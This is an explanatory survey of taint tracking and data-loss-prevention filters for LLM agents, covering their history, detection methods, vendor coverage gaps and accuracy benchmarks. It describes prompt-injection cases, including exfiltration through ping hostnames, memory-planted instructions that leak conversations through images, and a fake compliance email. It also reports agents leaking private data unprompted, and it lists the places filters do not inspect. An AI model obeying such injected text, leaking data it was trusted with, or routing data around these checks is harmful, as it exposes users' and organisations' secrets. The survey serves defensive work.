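# Taint tracking and data-loss-prevention filters in LLM agents: what they catch and where they fail

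## What is a leak from an LLM agent, and what are taint tracking and data-loss prevention?

An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop that lets it call tools, such as a mail client or a web browser, and read what they return. An agent that can read private data and send messages can leak that data by sending it to the wrong person. Two kinds of software are meant to prevent this. Data-loss prevention (DLP) filters, or content filters, inspect text for sensitive data such as passwords, card numbers and medical details, and block, mask or report what they find. Taint tracking labels each piece of data as it enters the system, copies the label to anything the system makes from that data, and checks the label before the agent acts. Both are much older than language models. Companies bought DLP to monitor their networks, and taint tracking was developed in programming languages and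 operating systems.

A leak, or exfiltration, is the movement of data to someone not entitled to it. The same message can be ordinary work or a leak depending on who receives it, as when a salary figure goes to a supplier instead of the payroll office. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a paper on privacy defences for agents, therefore defines a leak by context, according to whether the flow from the person the data concerns, through the agent, to the recipient suits the task and the relationship. This is hard to check automatically because the task and the relationship are often not recorded anywhere software can read.

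### The agent loop

Take a mail assistant. It can read its user's inbox, fetch web addresses and send mail, and it holds an API key, a password that programs use to call a private or paid service. The user asks it to summarise the week's messages about a project and send the summary to a manager. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use nearly the same scenario, and their description of the loop applies to most agents:

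1. The application assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions (the system message), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request.
2. The model produces text. This is either a reply for the user or a structured request to call a tool, here a search of the inbox.
3. The application runs the tool, or declines to.
4. The application appends the result to the conversation history.
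5. The application turns the whole history into one string and gives it to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final reply.

To send an email, the model produces a request, and ordinary software decides whether to carry it out. A security check can therefore inspect the request before any email is sent.

The trouble comes from step 5. After a few passes, the context (all the text the model is given at one step) holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, private messages, perhaps the API key, and text that strangers wrote in the emails and web pages the assistant opened. The history marks each message with a role (system, user, assistant or tool). But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer-security researchers, points out that the model still processes trusted and untrusted parts together as a single stream of tokens.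 A database can keep the two apart with a parameterised query, because the engine then never interprets a customer's input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent, since inside them "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritise some parts of its context over others, which makes an attack harder but doesn't reliably separate trusted from untrusted text.

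### Three causes of leaks

**Prompt injection** is text in the data an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The term dates from 2022. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. In the mail assistant's case, a stranger sends an email asking it to forward another message to an outside address, and the assistant reads the email while looking for project updates.

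Early injections were blunt commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes newer ones as closer to social engineering, which means manipulating people with plausible stories. Its example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up on a company restructuring and claims that the assistant already has authorisation to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. In testing, it worked 50% of the time with one user request. OpenAI also reports that most attempts to extract secrets fail because the model refuses, but this is a vendor's account of its own product and covers only the attacks OpenAI knows about.

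Security engineers already called a program in this position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics, and the billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler had permission to write to that file even though the user did not, and it had no way to specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it, so that users cannot direct the compiler to a file they could not write to themselves.

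The mail assistant is also a confused deputy. It can read the inbox and the stranger cannot, but the stranger's text influences what it does. David C thinks the assistant is a worse case than the compiler, because engineers can repair a classical deputy while a language model is "inherently confusable". He recommends limiting what the agent can do. He also repeats a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should have its privileges reduced to that party's. Taint tracking is one way to enforce something like that rule.

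**The model's own mistakes** can cause leaks without an attacker. *AgentCIScope* (2026) ran current agents on 936 harmless tasks and counted those in which private information went where it should not. Agents built on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 leaked relatively little. Agents built on Gemini 3.1 to 3.8, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 often leaked substantially more while finishing about as many tasks, so how well an agent completes tasks is a poor guide to how much it leaks. Leakage also depended on the software running the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked less in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, whereas GPT-6 Astra leaked less in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own Agents SDK. Repeated runs exposed leaks that the first run had not, so one test without a leak is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

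These mistakes can happen at several points in a task. An agent may fetch too much data. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 cases and found that unnecessary collection of sensitive data was widespread, and that privacy instructions in the prompt removed only a small fraction of it. An agent may also fetch the right data and then pass it to a tool, or enter it in a free-text field, that has no use for it. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) isolates this failure. Inference is the hardest case to define. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) set 1,000 tasks in which a sensitive conclusion follows only from combining several tool results. In one matched pair, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B picked the same tools and received the same evidence. GPT-5.4 did not report the conclusion, but Qwen3-32B worked out that a marker in the data indicated a person's justice status and included this in an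 answer that did not call for it, although no single record contained the fact in that form.

**Disclosure to the model's provider** is the remaining cause. The leak is complete once the text reaches the model, whatever the model does next. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6832* (2026) reproduces a Politico story about the acting head of CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, who uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The uploads set off several automated security warnings, which evidently did not prevent them. The Department of Homeland Security then reviewed the possible exposure, according to reporting cited in a letter from Senator Grassley (2026) to the official.

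An agent on a hosted model routinely does what that person did with a browser, because each pass through the loop sends the accumulated history to whoever runs the model. If an outside company runs it, each email the assistant opens leaves the organization before the assistant requests its next tool call. Whether this counts as a leak depends on the contract and the data.

### Appearance and origin

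A content filter checks what text looks like, while taint tracking follows where it came from. Suppose the mail assistant has drafted a message to an outside address. If the draft contains the API key, a filter has a fair chance of catching it, because many keys have a recognisable form. If the draft contains a two-line paraphrase of a confidential email about layoffs, the filter may find nothing to recognise, but a taint tracker that labelled the mailbox as private will have carried that label to the draft. A filter can also wrongly flag a phone number copied from a company's public contact page as personal data, even though its taint label marks it as public. And if somebody pastes a live password into a document that nobody labelled private, there is no label to make the taint tracker block it, though the filter might.

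Ordinary permissions do not solve the problem, because the assistant needs permission both to read mail and to send it, and each permission is reasonable alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes access control as a yes-or-no gate on whether the agent may use a resource. Information-flow control, which is taint tracking plus a policy on what the labels allow, governs where the data may go afterwards.

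The terms "source" and "sink" come from program analysis. A source is where data enters the agent, and a sink is an operation that can send data out or change something. But writers use "source" in two ways. Privacy researchers usually mean the place a secret comes from. In OpenAI's source-sink analysis of ChatGPT, the source is the attacker's way in, such as a web page, and the sink is the capability that becomes dangerous as a result. Taint trackers for agents therefore keep a confidentiality label, for who may read the data, and an integrity label, for whether the data comes from a trusted place. An inbox needs both labels because it holds the user's secrets as well as text from strangers. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a retrieved passage is called "evidence" in research on citation, "context" in research on retrieval, and a "taint source" in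 security.

### Where a check can act

There are four places in the mail assistant's loop where software can step in.

- **Before the model.** A filter can mask the API key or look for injected instructions, and a taint tracker attaches its first labels. For data that must not reach an outside provider, this is the checkpoint that counts. It is a weak place to stop injection: OpenAI reports that "AI firewalls", which sort incoming text into malicious and ordinary, usually miss fully developed attacks, because the job amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.
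- **Before a tool call.** The application now has the exact request in hand, with the tool, the recipient and the text. A filter can scan the text. A taint tracker can compare labels with the destination; in the design by Costa and colleagues, an assistant whose context contains an untrusted email may not send mail to an external address.
- **At the network boundary.** An egress proxy, a server that all outbound traffic must pass through, can catch what the tool check misjudged. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once asked for human approval before many shell commands but let the network utility *ping* run without it. Security researchers showed that an injected instruction could make the agent put secrets into the name of the machine to contact, so that the routine lookup of that name delivered them to an attacker's server.
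- **Before output is shown.** This looks unnecessary, since users may read their own mail. But a chat window that displays an image first fetches it from a web address, and the address can contain data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app that planted instructions in the app's long-term memory and then sent out the user's later conversations through invisible images. OpenAI's countermeasure, Safe Url, detects when an address would transmit something the assistant learned in the conversation, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request.

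### Where the two methods came from

The theory behind taint tracking dates to 1976, when Denning objected in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* that most access controls governed immediate access to a file and ignored where its contents could go next. Her model gives every object a security class. The operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from two objects, and the relation → specifies which classes may flow into which. If a program computes a value from *a* and *b* and stores it in *c*, security requires class(*a*) ⊕ class(*b*) → class(*c*). A report that combines medical and financial records may therefore go only to places cleared for both.

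Denning also separated explicit flows, where a program copies or transforms data, from implicit ones, where the program's choice of action reveals something about the data. Suppose *b* starts at 1, and the program sets it to 0 only if *a* is 0. Anyone who then looks at *b* knows whether *a* was 0, even if the program left *b* at 1. The mail assistant can leak in the same way if its decision to send a message depends on what it read.

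Perl, a scripting language popular for early web servers, brought a simple version of taint tracking into everyday use. In taint mode, described in the Perl documentation's *perlsec*, the interpreter marks all data from outside the program as tainted and stops with an error if tainted data is about to reach a system shell or modify a file. A programmer removes the mark by extracting part of the value with a text pattern, and is responsible for choosing that pattern carefully. According to the manual, the mechanism exists "to prevent stupid mistakes, not to remove the need for thought". Taint mode protects only integrity. It does not check what a program prints, so it does nothing to keep secrets from leaking.

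*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) aimed to protect confidentiality. It modified Android to label data from sources such as the GPS receiver and the address book, follow it through variables, files and messages between apps, and log it when it reached the network. In a test of 30 popular apps, it flagged 105 transmissions of labelled data. The researchers judged 37 of them clearly legitimate and counted the other 68, spread over 20 apps, as potential misuse. Half of the apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. All 105 transmissions did contain data from the labelled sources, but tracking the data could not establish whether sending it was appropriate. TaintDroid did not track implicit flows, as its designers acknowledged.

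Perl and TaintDroid could track taint through a program one variable at a time. A language model mixes everything in its context, so data can't be tracked this way inside it. For now, the safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs.

DLP came out of corporate security, with less theory behind it. Liu and Kuhn (2010), in *Data Loss Prevention*, explained that a typical enterprise sent and received millions of emails and kept losing some of the data that customers and regulators expected it to protect. Rich (2007), in *Understanding and Selecting a Data Loss Prevention (DLP/CMF/CMP) Solution*, an early buyer's guide, defined the products by their "deep content analysis" of data in storage, on the network and in use on people's computers. A DLP product was supposed to open a zip archive, find a PDF embedded in a Word file, and detect that one paragraph matched a protected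 document. Rich rated such products highly effective against mistakes and bad business processes, but at least a few years away from stopping a knowledgeable attacker. He said most of the risk did not come from such attackers. That was a reasonable assumption for software monitoring employees, but it is less safe for a mail assistant, which reads messages from anyone who has the address.

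## How do content filters find secrets and personal data?

Someone has to specify what a content filter should look for, for example by writing down the format of a card number, uploading a table of customers or labelling a document. The mail assistant's API key, the names in its inbox and the email about layoffs each suit a different method, so most products combine several.

### Patterns and checksums

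The most common detector is a regular expression, which describes what a string looks like, such as four groups of four digits. According to Pdf Tools, which makes document-redaction software, the software typically searches the text for each pattern, can discard matches with an impossible format, can test a checksum, and assigns higher confidence to matches with related words nearby.

A checksum is a test built into a number, originally to catch typing errors. Card numbers use the Luhn algorithm. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. The test number 4012 8888 8888 1881 passes with a total of 90. A random 16-digit number has a one in ten chance of passing, so the checksum rules out about 90% of the order numbers and tracking codes that happen to have the right length.

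Many identifiers have no checksum. A driver's licence number, for example, could be any nine-digit number, according to the documentation for Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding personally identifiable information (PII). Presidio therefore also looks at the surrounding words. But a filter that relies on context may miss a number that appears alone. In a June 2026 forum post, *Model Armor Not Detecting PII When Sensitive Values Lack Context*, a developer reported that Google's filter masked that same test number after the words "He paid with" but ignored it on its own. This is one user's test, but *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, a manual page for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, also advises against submitting single words or short phrases. Agents' tool requests often put an account number alone in a field, with no sentence around it.

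Pattern matching also can't find a type of secret until someone has written a pattern for it. According to Google Cloud's *Sensitive Data Protection release notes*, Google's detection service gained dedicated detectors for Anthropic, Gemini and OpenAI API keys in August 2026, years after developers started using such keys. Until then, customers had to write their own patterns or hope that a more general detector would catch them.

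### Entropy

Some passwords and keys have no fixed format. To find them, scanners measure how varied the characters in a string are, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string taken up by one character, and the sum runs over each distinct character. The result is in bits per character.

The word "password" has a Shannon entropy of 2.75 bits per character. Six of its eight letters appear once, so each has p = 1/8 and contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, which makes 2.25 together. The *s* appears twice, so it has p = 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. A random string of eight different characters, such as "k7Qz9mX2", scores only slightly higher, at 3.0.

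Short strings have a low maximum entropy. Entropy is highest when no character repeats. Each character then has probability 1/n, where n is the string's length, so the entropy H equals log₂ n. A 16-character string can therefore reach at most 4.0, so a rule that fires above 4.0 can never flag a string shorter than 17 characters, however random it is. A rule that fires above 4.5 needs at least 23 characters.

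A string's entropy is also limited by the size of its alphabet. Hexadecimal strings use only 16 symbols, so they can't exceed 4.0 bits per character at any length. A comment in the code of KeyHog, an open-source scanner, recommends a threshold of 4.5 partly because it avoids flagging hexadecimal hashes, which are usually harmless. But it also misses every hexadecimal API key unless another rule catches it. The scanner *detect-secrets* addresses this with separate thresholds for hexadecimal and for base64, an encoding with 64 symbols.

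Ordinary words can also have high entropy. The string "thequickbrownfox" has 16 letters and repeats only the *o*, so it scores 3.875. The scanner Gitleaks uses a cutoff of 3.5 for generic secrets, according to *Rare Not Random*, an essay by its creator. The essay proposes instead measuring how well a language model's tokenizer compresses the string, because tokenizers turn common words into few tokens and break random keys into many. According to Aikido's announcement of Betterleaks, a scanner that uses this method, the method kept 98.6% of the real secrets in a set of labelled credentials, compared with 70.4% for entropy.

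Filters usually apply both measures only after a pattern has picked out candidates. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, documents a generic detector that looks for a variable whose name contains a word such as "secret", "token" or "auth", followed by an assignment sign and a value of 16 to 1,024 characters. It then tests the value's entropy. This suits source code, but in an email a colleague might write "here's the login you wanted" and paste the password on the next line, and the detector would find no candidate to test.

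### Names and topics

People's names have no fixed format, so filters find them with named-entity recognition. This uses a model trained on labelled text to mark each stretch of a sentence as a person, a place, an organisation or nothing of interest. The model can use the rest of the sentence to classify "Jordan" as a person or a country. According to Microsoft, Presidio can load such models from several open-source libraries and run them alongside its patterns. The model must have been trained on enough examples of the right kind of entity in the right language.

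Detection also depends on what the vendor counts as an entity. AWS documents that its name detector ignores "Jane Doe Street" and "John Doe Organization", and that a city mentioned alone does not count as an address. These choices are sensible, but they leave out many ways to identify someone, such as "the mayor's eldest daughter", which contains no name, address or number.

Other classifiers judge a whole document. Google Cloud's *Sensitive Data Protection release notes* list detectors for invoices and medical records. These classifiers need a category that someone has defined and trained them to recognize, and information a company isn't ready to disclose is not a standard category. A language model can work from a looser description. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a security check in Claude Code can be a prompt to a model. A team could describe a secret project in a few sentences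 and ask whether a message reveals it. This needs no pattern or training data, but it relies on another language model reading text that an attacker may have written.

### Known data and labelled documents

A company can cut down on guessing by giving the filter its own records. Microsoft Purview, a suite of data-protection tools for businesses, calls this exact data match. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes how it works:

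1. The company prepares a table of sensitive records, with up to 100 million rows, and picks a primary field such as the social security number.
2. It hashes the values, which means turning each into a scrambled code that is impractical to reverse, and adds a secret or random "salt" to make guessing harder. It uploads only the hashes.
3. When Purview scans a message, an ordinary pattern first finds anything that looks like a social security number.
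4. Purview hashes that candidate and looks it up. It also checks whether other fields from the record, such as the surname or date of birth, appear nearby.

A random nine-digit number no longer triggers an alert, because it isn't in the table. But the filter starts the lookup only after it finds the primary field. If that field is the social security number, an email that contains a patient's name and diagnosis but not the number never reaches step 4.

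Document fingerprinting detects completed copies of standard forms. A company uploads a blank form, such as a patent application, and Purview stores a hash of its wording, then looks for documents that contain the same wording with the blanks filled in. An administrator can require an exact match or set a threshold between 30% and 90% of the text. Microsoft warns that fingerprinting misses password-protected files, files that contain only images, files over 4 MB, and documents that lack some of the original form's text, though this last limit seems to conflict with the partial-matching option. If an agent reads a completed patent form and summarises the invention in an email, the email will normally omit the form's wording, so fingerprinting is much less likely to catch it than a copy of the form.

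Both methods were built for email and file storage. Microsoft lists Exchange, SharePoint and OneDrive among the places where they work, but not Copilot, its AI assistant for Office.

Sensitivity labels simplify filtering but make more work for staff. A person or an automatic rule marks a document "Highly Confidential", and the filter reads the label instead of the text. In Copilot, a policy can keep the assistant from using the contents of labelled files and emails, although Microsoft notes that these items may still appear in the citations. This approach is similar to the confidentiality labels in taint tracking, and it would protect the layoffs email if its author remembered to label it.

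### What happens after a match

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to send a supplier the company's bank account number so that the supplier can pay a refund. A filter finds the number in the draft, and the supplier can pay only if the filter lets the number through.

**Blocking** stops the request. Bedrock Guardrails throws away the whole prompt or response and returns a message the customer wrote in advance. The user then has to send the number by hand. Coding agents can sometimes recover because GitGuardian's message identifies the secret, so the agent can remove it and try again.

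**Masking** replaces the value with its type, such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}. This works well for a summary of customer complaints. But the supplier can't make a payment if the account number has been replaced with {US_BANK_ACCOUNT_NUMBER}, and the assistant can't send the message if the filter masks the recipient too. The model also can't distinguish between two people whose names have both been replaced with {NAME}.

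A **reversible placeholder** avoids some of this. The software replaces the account number with a unique token such as ACCOUNT_1, keeps the real value outside the model, and puts it back when the tool runs. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists tokenizing among the transformations available to customers, and the menu on Microsoft's *Design* page lists a Presidio tutorial on encryption and decryption. With the placeholder, the model can write the email without seeing the account number, but it can't check that the number belongs to the right bank or do anything else that depends on the digits. Restoring the value also releases data. If an injected instruction has changed the recipient, the software will insert the real number into the attacker's email unless something also checks the destination.

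**Asking a person** keeps the real value available. Purview can warn someone who is about to email a protected document and let them override the warning with a business justification. The warning only helps if someone is there to answer it, and people tire of answering. GitGuardian's *Invalid secrets no longer block your developers and AI coding agents* (2026) reports that developers turn the checks off when false interruptions come a few times a day. In response, GitGuardian stopped blocking keys that the issuing service has confirmed are invalid.

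**Logging** lets everything through and keeps a record. Google recommends starting this way to see how often a filter would interfere before letting it do so. Microsoft's default policy for Copilot also starts in simulation mode, where Microsoft says Purview only logs the event. A company can therefore run a filter and record many detections without stopping any leaks. Even in blocking mode, Google's Model Armor only returns a verdict, and the application that called it has to do the blocking.

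Masking can leave the original value in logs and traces. If a Bedrock customer has turned on logging of model requests, the log keeps the unmasked input. The diagnostic trace that Bedrock returns to the application also includes the original value by design.

### Gateways and platform controls

Many companies put the filter in a gateway, a server between their applications and the model. The gateway applies the same rules to every application, and an administrator can set separate rules for prompts and responses. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, for example, lets a customer choose for each whether to record, block or anonymise sensitive data.

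In the agent loop, the application sends each tool result back to the model through the gateway, but the tool's own traffic, such as its connection to the mail server, doesn't pass through it. Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks*, a guide for developers, therefore goes a little too far when it argues that gateways have lost their significance because coding agents now edit files and call tools on the developer's own machine, out of the gateway's reach.

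The filter also may not check all the text that passes through the gateway. AWS states that Bedrock's sensitive-information filter does not evaluate the arguments the model generates for tool calls, tool results, or tool descriptions. For an agent, these are the most important places to look. The mail assistant's outgoing email is a tool-call argument, so even with the filter switched on in both directions, Bedrock can mask a bank account number in a chat reply to the company's own employee and let the same number go out in an email to a stranger. To have that email checked, a developer has to add a separate filter before the tool runs.

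Purview searches for card numbers and other sensitive types only in what the user types into Copilot's prompt, not in files uploaded with it. When Copilot fetches an email by itself, only the rules about labels and senders apply, so no rule covers a card number in an unlabelled message from a colleague. This design suits DLP's original purpose of protecting against careless employees, but an assistant gets most of its private data through retrieval.

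The new sender rule keeps mail from outside the organisation away from Copilot to reduce the risk of prompt injection. According to Microsoft, it compares the sender's domain with the company's own and ignores the body. This makes it, in effect, a crude integrity label. It would also stop the mail assistant from summarising anything a customer wrote. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) calls the rule a sensible addition, with a few minor problems in the preview version.

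The vendors' documentation lists these exclusions:

| Product | What it checks | What it does not inspect or cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Text in prompts and responses | Tool-call arguments, tool results and tool definitions; the model's reasoning blocks, AWS adds elsewhere |
| Model Armor with Sensitive Data Protection (Google Cloud) | Prompts, responses, common document types and some images | Text in Base64, hexadecimal or URL encoding; earlier turns of the conversation; audio and video; images inside files |
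| Purview DLP for Copilot (Microsoft) | Typed prompts, and labels on files and emails | Contents of uploaded files; for labels, calendar invites and emails sent before 2025 |
| Presidio (Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer package*) | Whatever the developer passes to it | No fixed list, and no guarantee of finding all sensitive data |

Some of these limits change over time, and others depend on settings. Purview's label rule originally covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, but Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored. Model Armor's basic mode looks for only six kinds of data, including card numbers, US social security numbers and Google Cloud keys. Customers have to configure the advanced mode to catch anything else.

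### Hooks in coding agents

A hook is a program that the agent's software runs automatically at a fixed point in the loop. Claude Code can run hooks when the user submits a prompt and before and after each tool call. Before a tool call, the hook receives the tool's name and arguments. It can deny the call, and Claude Code then passes the reason to the model. If the hook returns no decision, the normal permission rules apply.

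Hooks provide the check that Bedrock's filter lacks, because they receive the actual command or message before anything happens. GitGuardian's *Prevent leaks with AI Hooks* describes a scanner, ggshield, that uses all three points and recognises more than 600 types of secret. In nearly all the supported assistants, it can block a prompt, command or file read that contains a key. Catching a key in a tool's output is harder, because the tool has already run. Codex and Mistral Vibe let ggshield withhold any output from the model, but they still write the raw text to a session file on the developer's computer. Claude Code lets it withhold the output of shell commands and file reads, but not of tools connected through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which is commonly used to attach things like a mailbox. In Cursor, VS Code, Copilot CLI and Kiro, the developer only gets a desktop notification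 after the model has received the key. Junie's command-line version doesn't run a hook after a tool runs.

Coverage also differs between scanners for the same agent. Sonar's integration with Claude Code scans prompts and runs before file reads and writes, whereas GitGuardian's also covers shell commands and MCP calls. GitHub (2026) offers secret scanning as a tool that runs only if the developer asks the agent to use it before committing code.

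ggshield checks each interaction by sending its content to GitGuardian's servers, so one more outside company receives the data. If the server doesn't answer in time, or the developer isn't logged in, ggshield by default lets the action run and shows a warning, according to GitGuardian's *Secret scanning for AI coding tools*. Customers can choose to block unscanned actions instead, but then the agent stops working whenever the scanner is unavailable.

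## How accurate are content filters on ordinary data?

Recall is the share of the sensitive items in a text that a filter flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Both depend heavily on the test. Presidio's recall was 100% in one 2026 evaluation and 13% in another.

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reported the perfect score after testing Presidio on 100 synthetic résumés that all followed one layout. Before the test, the researchers added patterns for addresses and birth dates, and a list of words Presidio would otherwise have mistaken for people, such as the "jack" in "pallet jack". *PIIBench* (2026) used a corpus merged from several sources, and counted an item as found only if Presidio marked its exact boundaries and type. The most common type was a financial entity, and Presidio found none of those. It also missed all 23 credit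 card numbers, though it has a detector for them.

A filter can have high average recall and still miss every instance of one kind of data. Yashwant and colleagues also tested a filter that combined regular expressions with a rule for the applicant's own name, which the system already knew. It caught 800 of 900 personal details (88.9%), including every instance of eight kinds of detail, but it missed all 100 names of the applicants' references, one per résumé. Its average recall would be lower on documents that mention more third parties. A name-recognition model fixed this failure and took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, compared with nine seconds for the call to the language model, so speed is a poor reason to leave it out.

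### Keys and passwords

False positives are an old complaint about secret scanners. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), the first comparison of such tools, reported that false positives made it hard to choose one. For the popular open-source scanners TruffleHog and Gitleaks, scores vary widely between newer tests.

*IssueGuard* (2026) ran both on GitHub issue reports, where developers describe bugs and sometimes paste in credentials. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 97 suspected leaks from public code repositories, 57 of them real. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) compared scanners on 194 credentials found in the JavaScript that one organisation's live web applications send to browsers. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that labels secrets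 and personal data. The test for secrets used CredData, a public collection of code with labelled credentials.

| Test data | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue reports (*IssueGuard*) | TruffleHog | 94% | 55% |
| | Gitleaks | 90% | 49% |
| | IssueGuard, a fine-tuned model | 93% | 92% |
| Suspected leaks in repositories (Wang and colleagues) | Gitleaks | 46% | 79% |
| | GPT-4o | 93% | 72% |
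| | Argus, several GPT-4o agents | 95% | 96% |
| JavaScript from live applications (Gorijala) | TruffleHog with six added rules | 37% | 90% |
| | SecretSifter | 78% | 86% |
| CredData (de Bourcy and colleagues) | Privacy Filter | 97% | 75% |

The best tool in each of the first three tests belongs to the people who ran the test. Wang and colleagues also drew all 97 cases from TruffleHog's findings, so their recall figures leave out any secret that TruffleHog missed. Even so, models that read the surrounding text seem to help distinguish real secrets from placeholders and sample keys that match the same patterns.

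Gorijala's results by type of secret explain TruffleHog's low recall. TruffleHog found all 11 JSON web tokens, 5 of 6 Google keys and 41 of 50 Azure client secrets, but none of the 54 subscription keys for Azure's API gateway. Those keys are plain strings of 32 hexadecimal characters, and TruffleHog had no rule for them. SecretSifter had one and found all 54. TruffleHog would have scored better on data from an organisation that used fewer Azure services.

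A rule can also miss a key because of the character that follows it. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, placed generated keys in different code snippets. Gitleaks missed six of the nine key types it covers whenever a comma, closing bracket or ampersand came next, because its rules for those types accept only certain characters after the key. Ampersands are common after keys in web addresses, which agents fetch often. Mishra's own scanner had a different bug and missed SendGrid keys that end in a hyphen, which are one in 64.

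Ordinary passwords are harder to detect, and there is less data on them. Gorijala's collection had only three plaintext user credentials, and every scanner except SecretSifter missed all three. De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on short synthetic examples. It found 71% of secrets when words identifying the secret came before it, 42% when they came after, and 36% when the secret stood alone. These secrets include both passwords and API keys, so recall on passwords alone could be higher or lower.

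### Names, addresses and other personal details

Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested detectors on 100 well-punctuated examples and 560 messy ones, with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or two languages in one sentence. The table gives recall for Presidio and for Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model:

| Type of data | Presidio, clean | Presidio, messy | Qwen, clean | Qwen, messy |
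|---|---|---|---|---|
| US social security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Credit card number | 90% | 70% | 100% | 54% |
| Phone number | 80% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Person's name | 97% | 95% | 73% | 78% |
| Location | 73% | 46% | 94% | 47% |

Presidio's patterns for social security numbers worked equally well on messy text, while both systems missed about half the locations. Many of these were invented towns such as "Kellieborough", which a model can't have memorised, so the systems might detect real towns more often. Qwen often labelled credit card numbers as social security numbers. The test counted these as misses, but a filter that masks everything it flags would still have hidden them, so Qwen's credit card result understates how many card numbers such a filter would hide. But the scoring is too lenient on partial matches. It accepts any overlap with the right answer, so a filter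 that masks half an address gets full credit.

Part of the false-positive problem is disagreement about what counts as private. *SurrogateShield* (2026) put Presidio's precision on dates of birth at 51%, because Presidio flags every date, including those of meetings and invoices. Privacy Filter had 98% recall and 94% precision on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic dataset. On SPY, a set of synthetic legal questions and medical consultations, these fell to 80% and 41%. Only details about the person asking the question are labeled as private in SPY, so flagging the name of that person's landlord counts as an error. De Bourcy and colleagues trained the model on a tenth of SPY's training data, and both figures rose to 96%. A company with its own definition of private data should probably expect something like the 80% and 41% until it trains the model on its own examples. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026),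 which counted a detection as correct only if its boundaries matched exactly, reported even lower scores for Privacy Filter without extra training, with 64–67% recall and 25–27% precision on legal and medical text.

Health, religion and criminal records are among the most damaging things to leak, and they rarely appear in a fixed format. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with 51 types of personal data and tested five detectors on 1,000 of its records. On the most sensitive types, Presidio's recall was 7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 77%. A model generated the benchmark's text, and Vats and colleagues warn that it may state sensitive facts more plainly than real documents do, which would inflate the language models' recall.

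Their results also depend heavily on the choice of average. F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1. Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.51 with every item weighted equally, but 0.25 with every type weighted equally. It has only eight categories, and *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) points out that they omit organisations and general locations by design.

### Other languages

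De Bourcy and colleagues gave Privacy Filter similar short examples in twelve languages. Its recall was 96% in English and between 72% and 82% in the others, which included Hindi, Arabic, Portuguese and Japanese. In Korean, which had the best recall after English, precision fell to 65%. On PII-Masking-300k, though, recall in Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish was 94–97%, close to English.

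General-purpose language models seem to handle different languages better than smaller detectors do. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat them in all 25 languages of the REDACT benchmark. Regular expressions still help, because a national identity number has the same format whatever language surrounds it. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) combined regular expressions with a language model for 13 locales with little training data. This combination had an F1 score 17% higher than language models alone and 82% higher than trained name recognisers.

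### Business secrets

Filters are rarely tested on confidential plans, such as the layoffs email in the mail assistant's inbox. One of the closer tests, in *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026), used filenames that reveal something sensitive, like "layoff_bob.pdf". Rules alone caught 40% of the sensitive names and flagged no harmless ones. Adding a small language model raised recall to 100%, but the test had only 30 examples.

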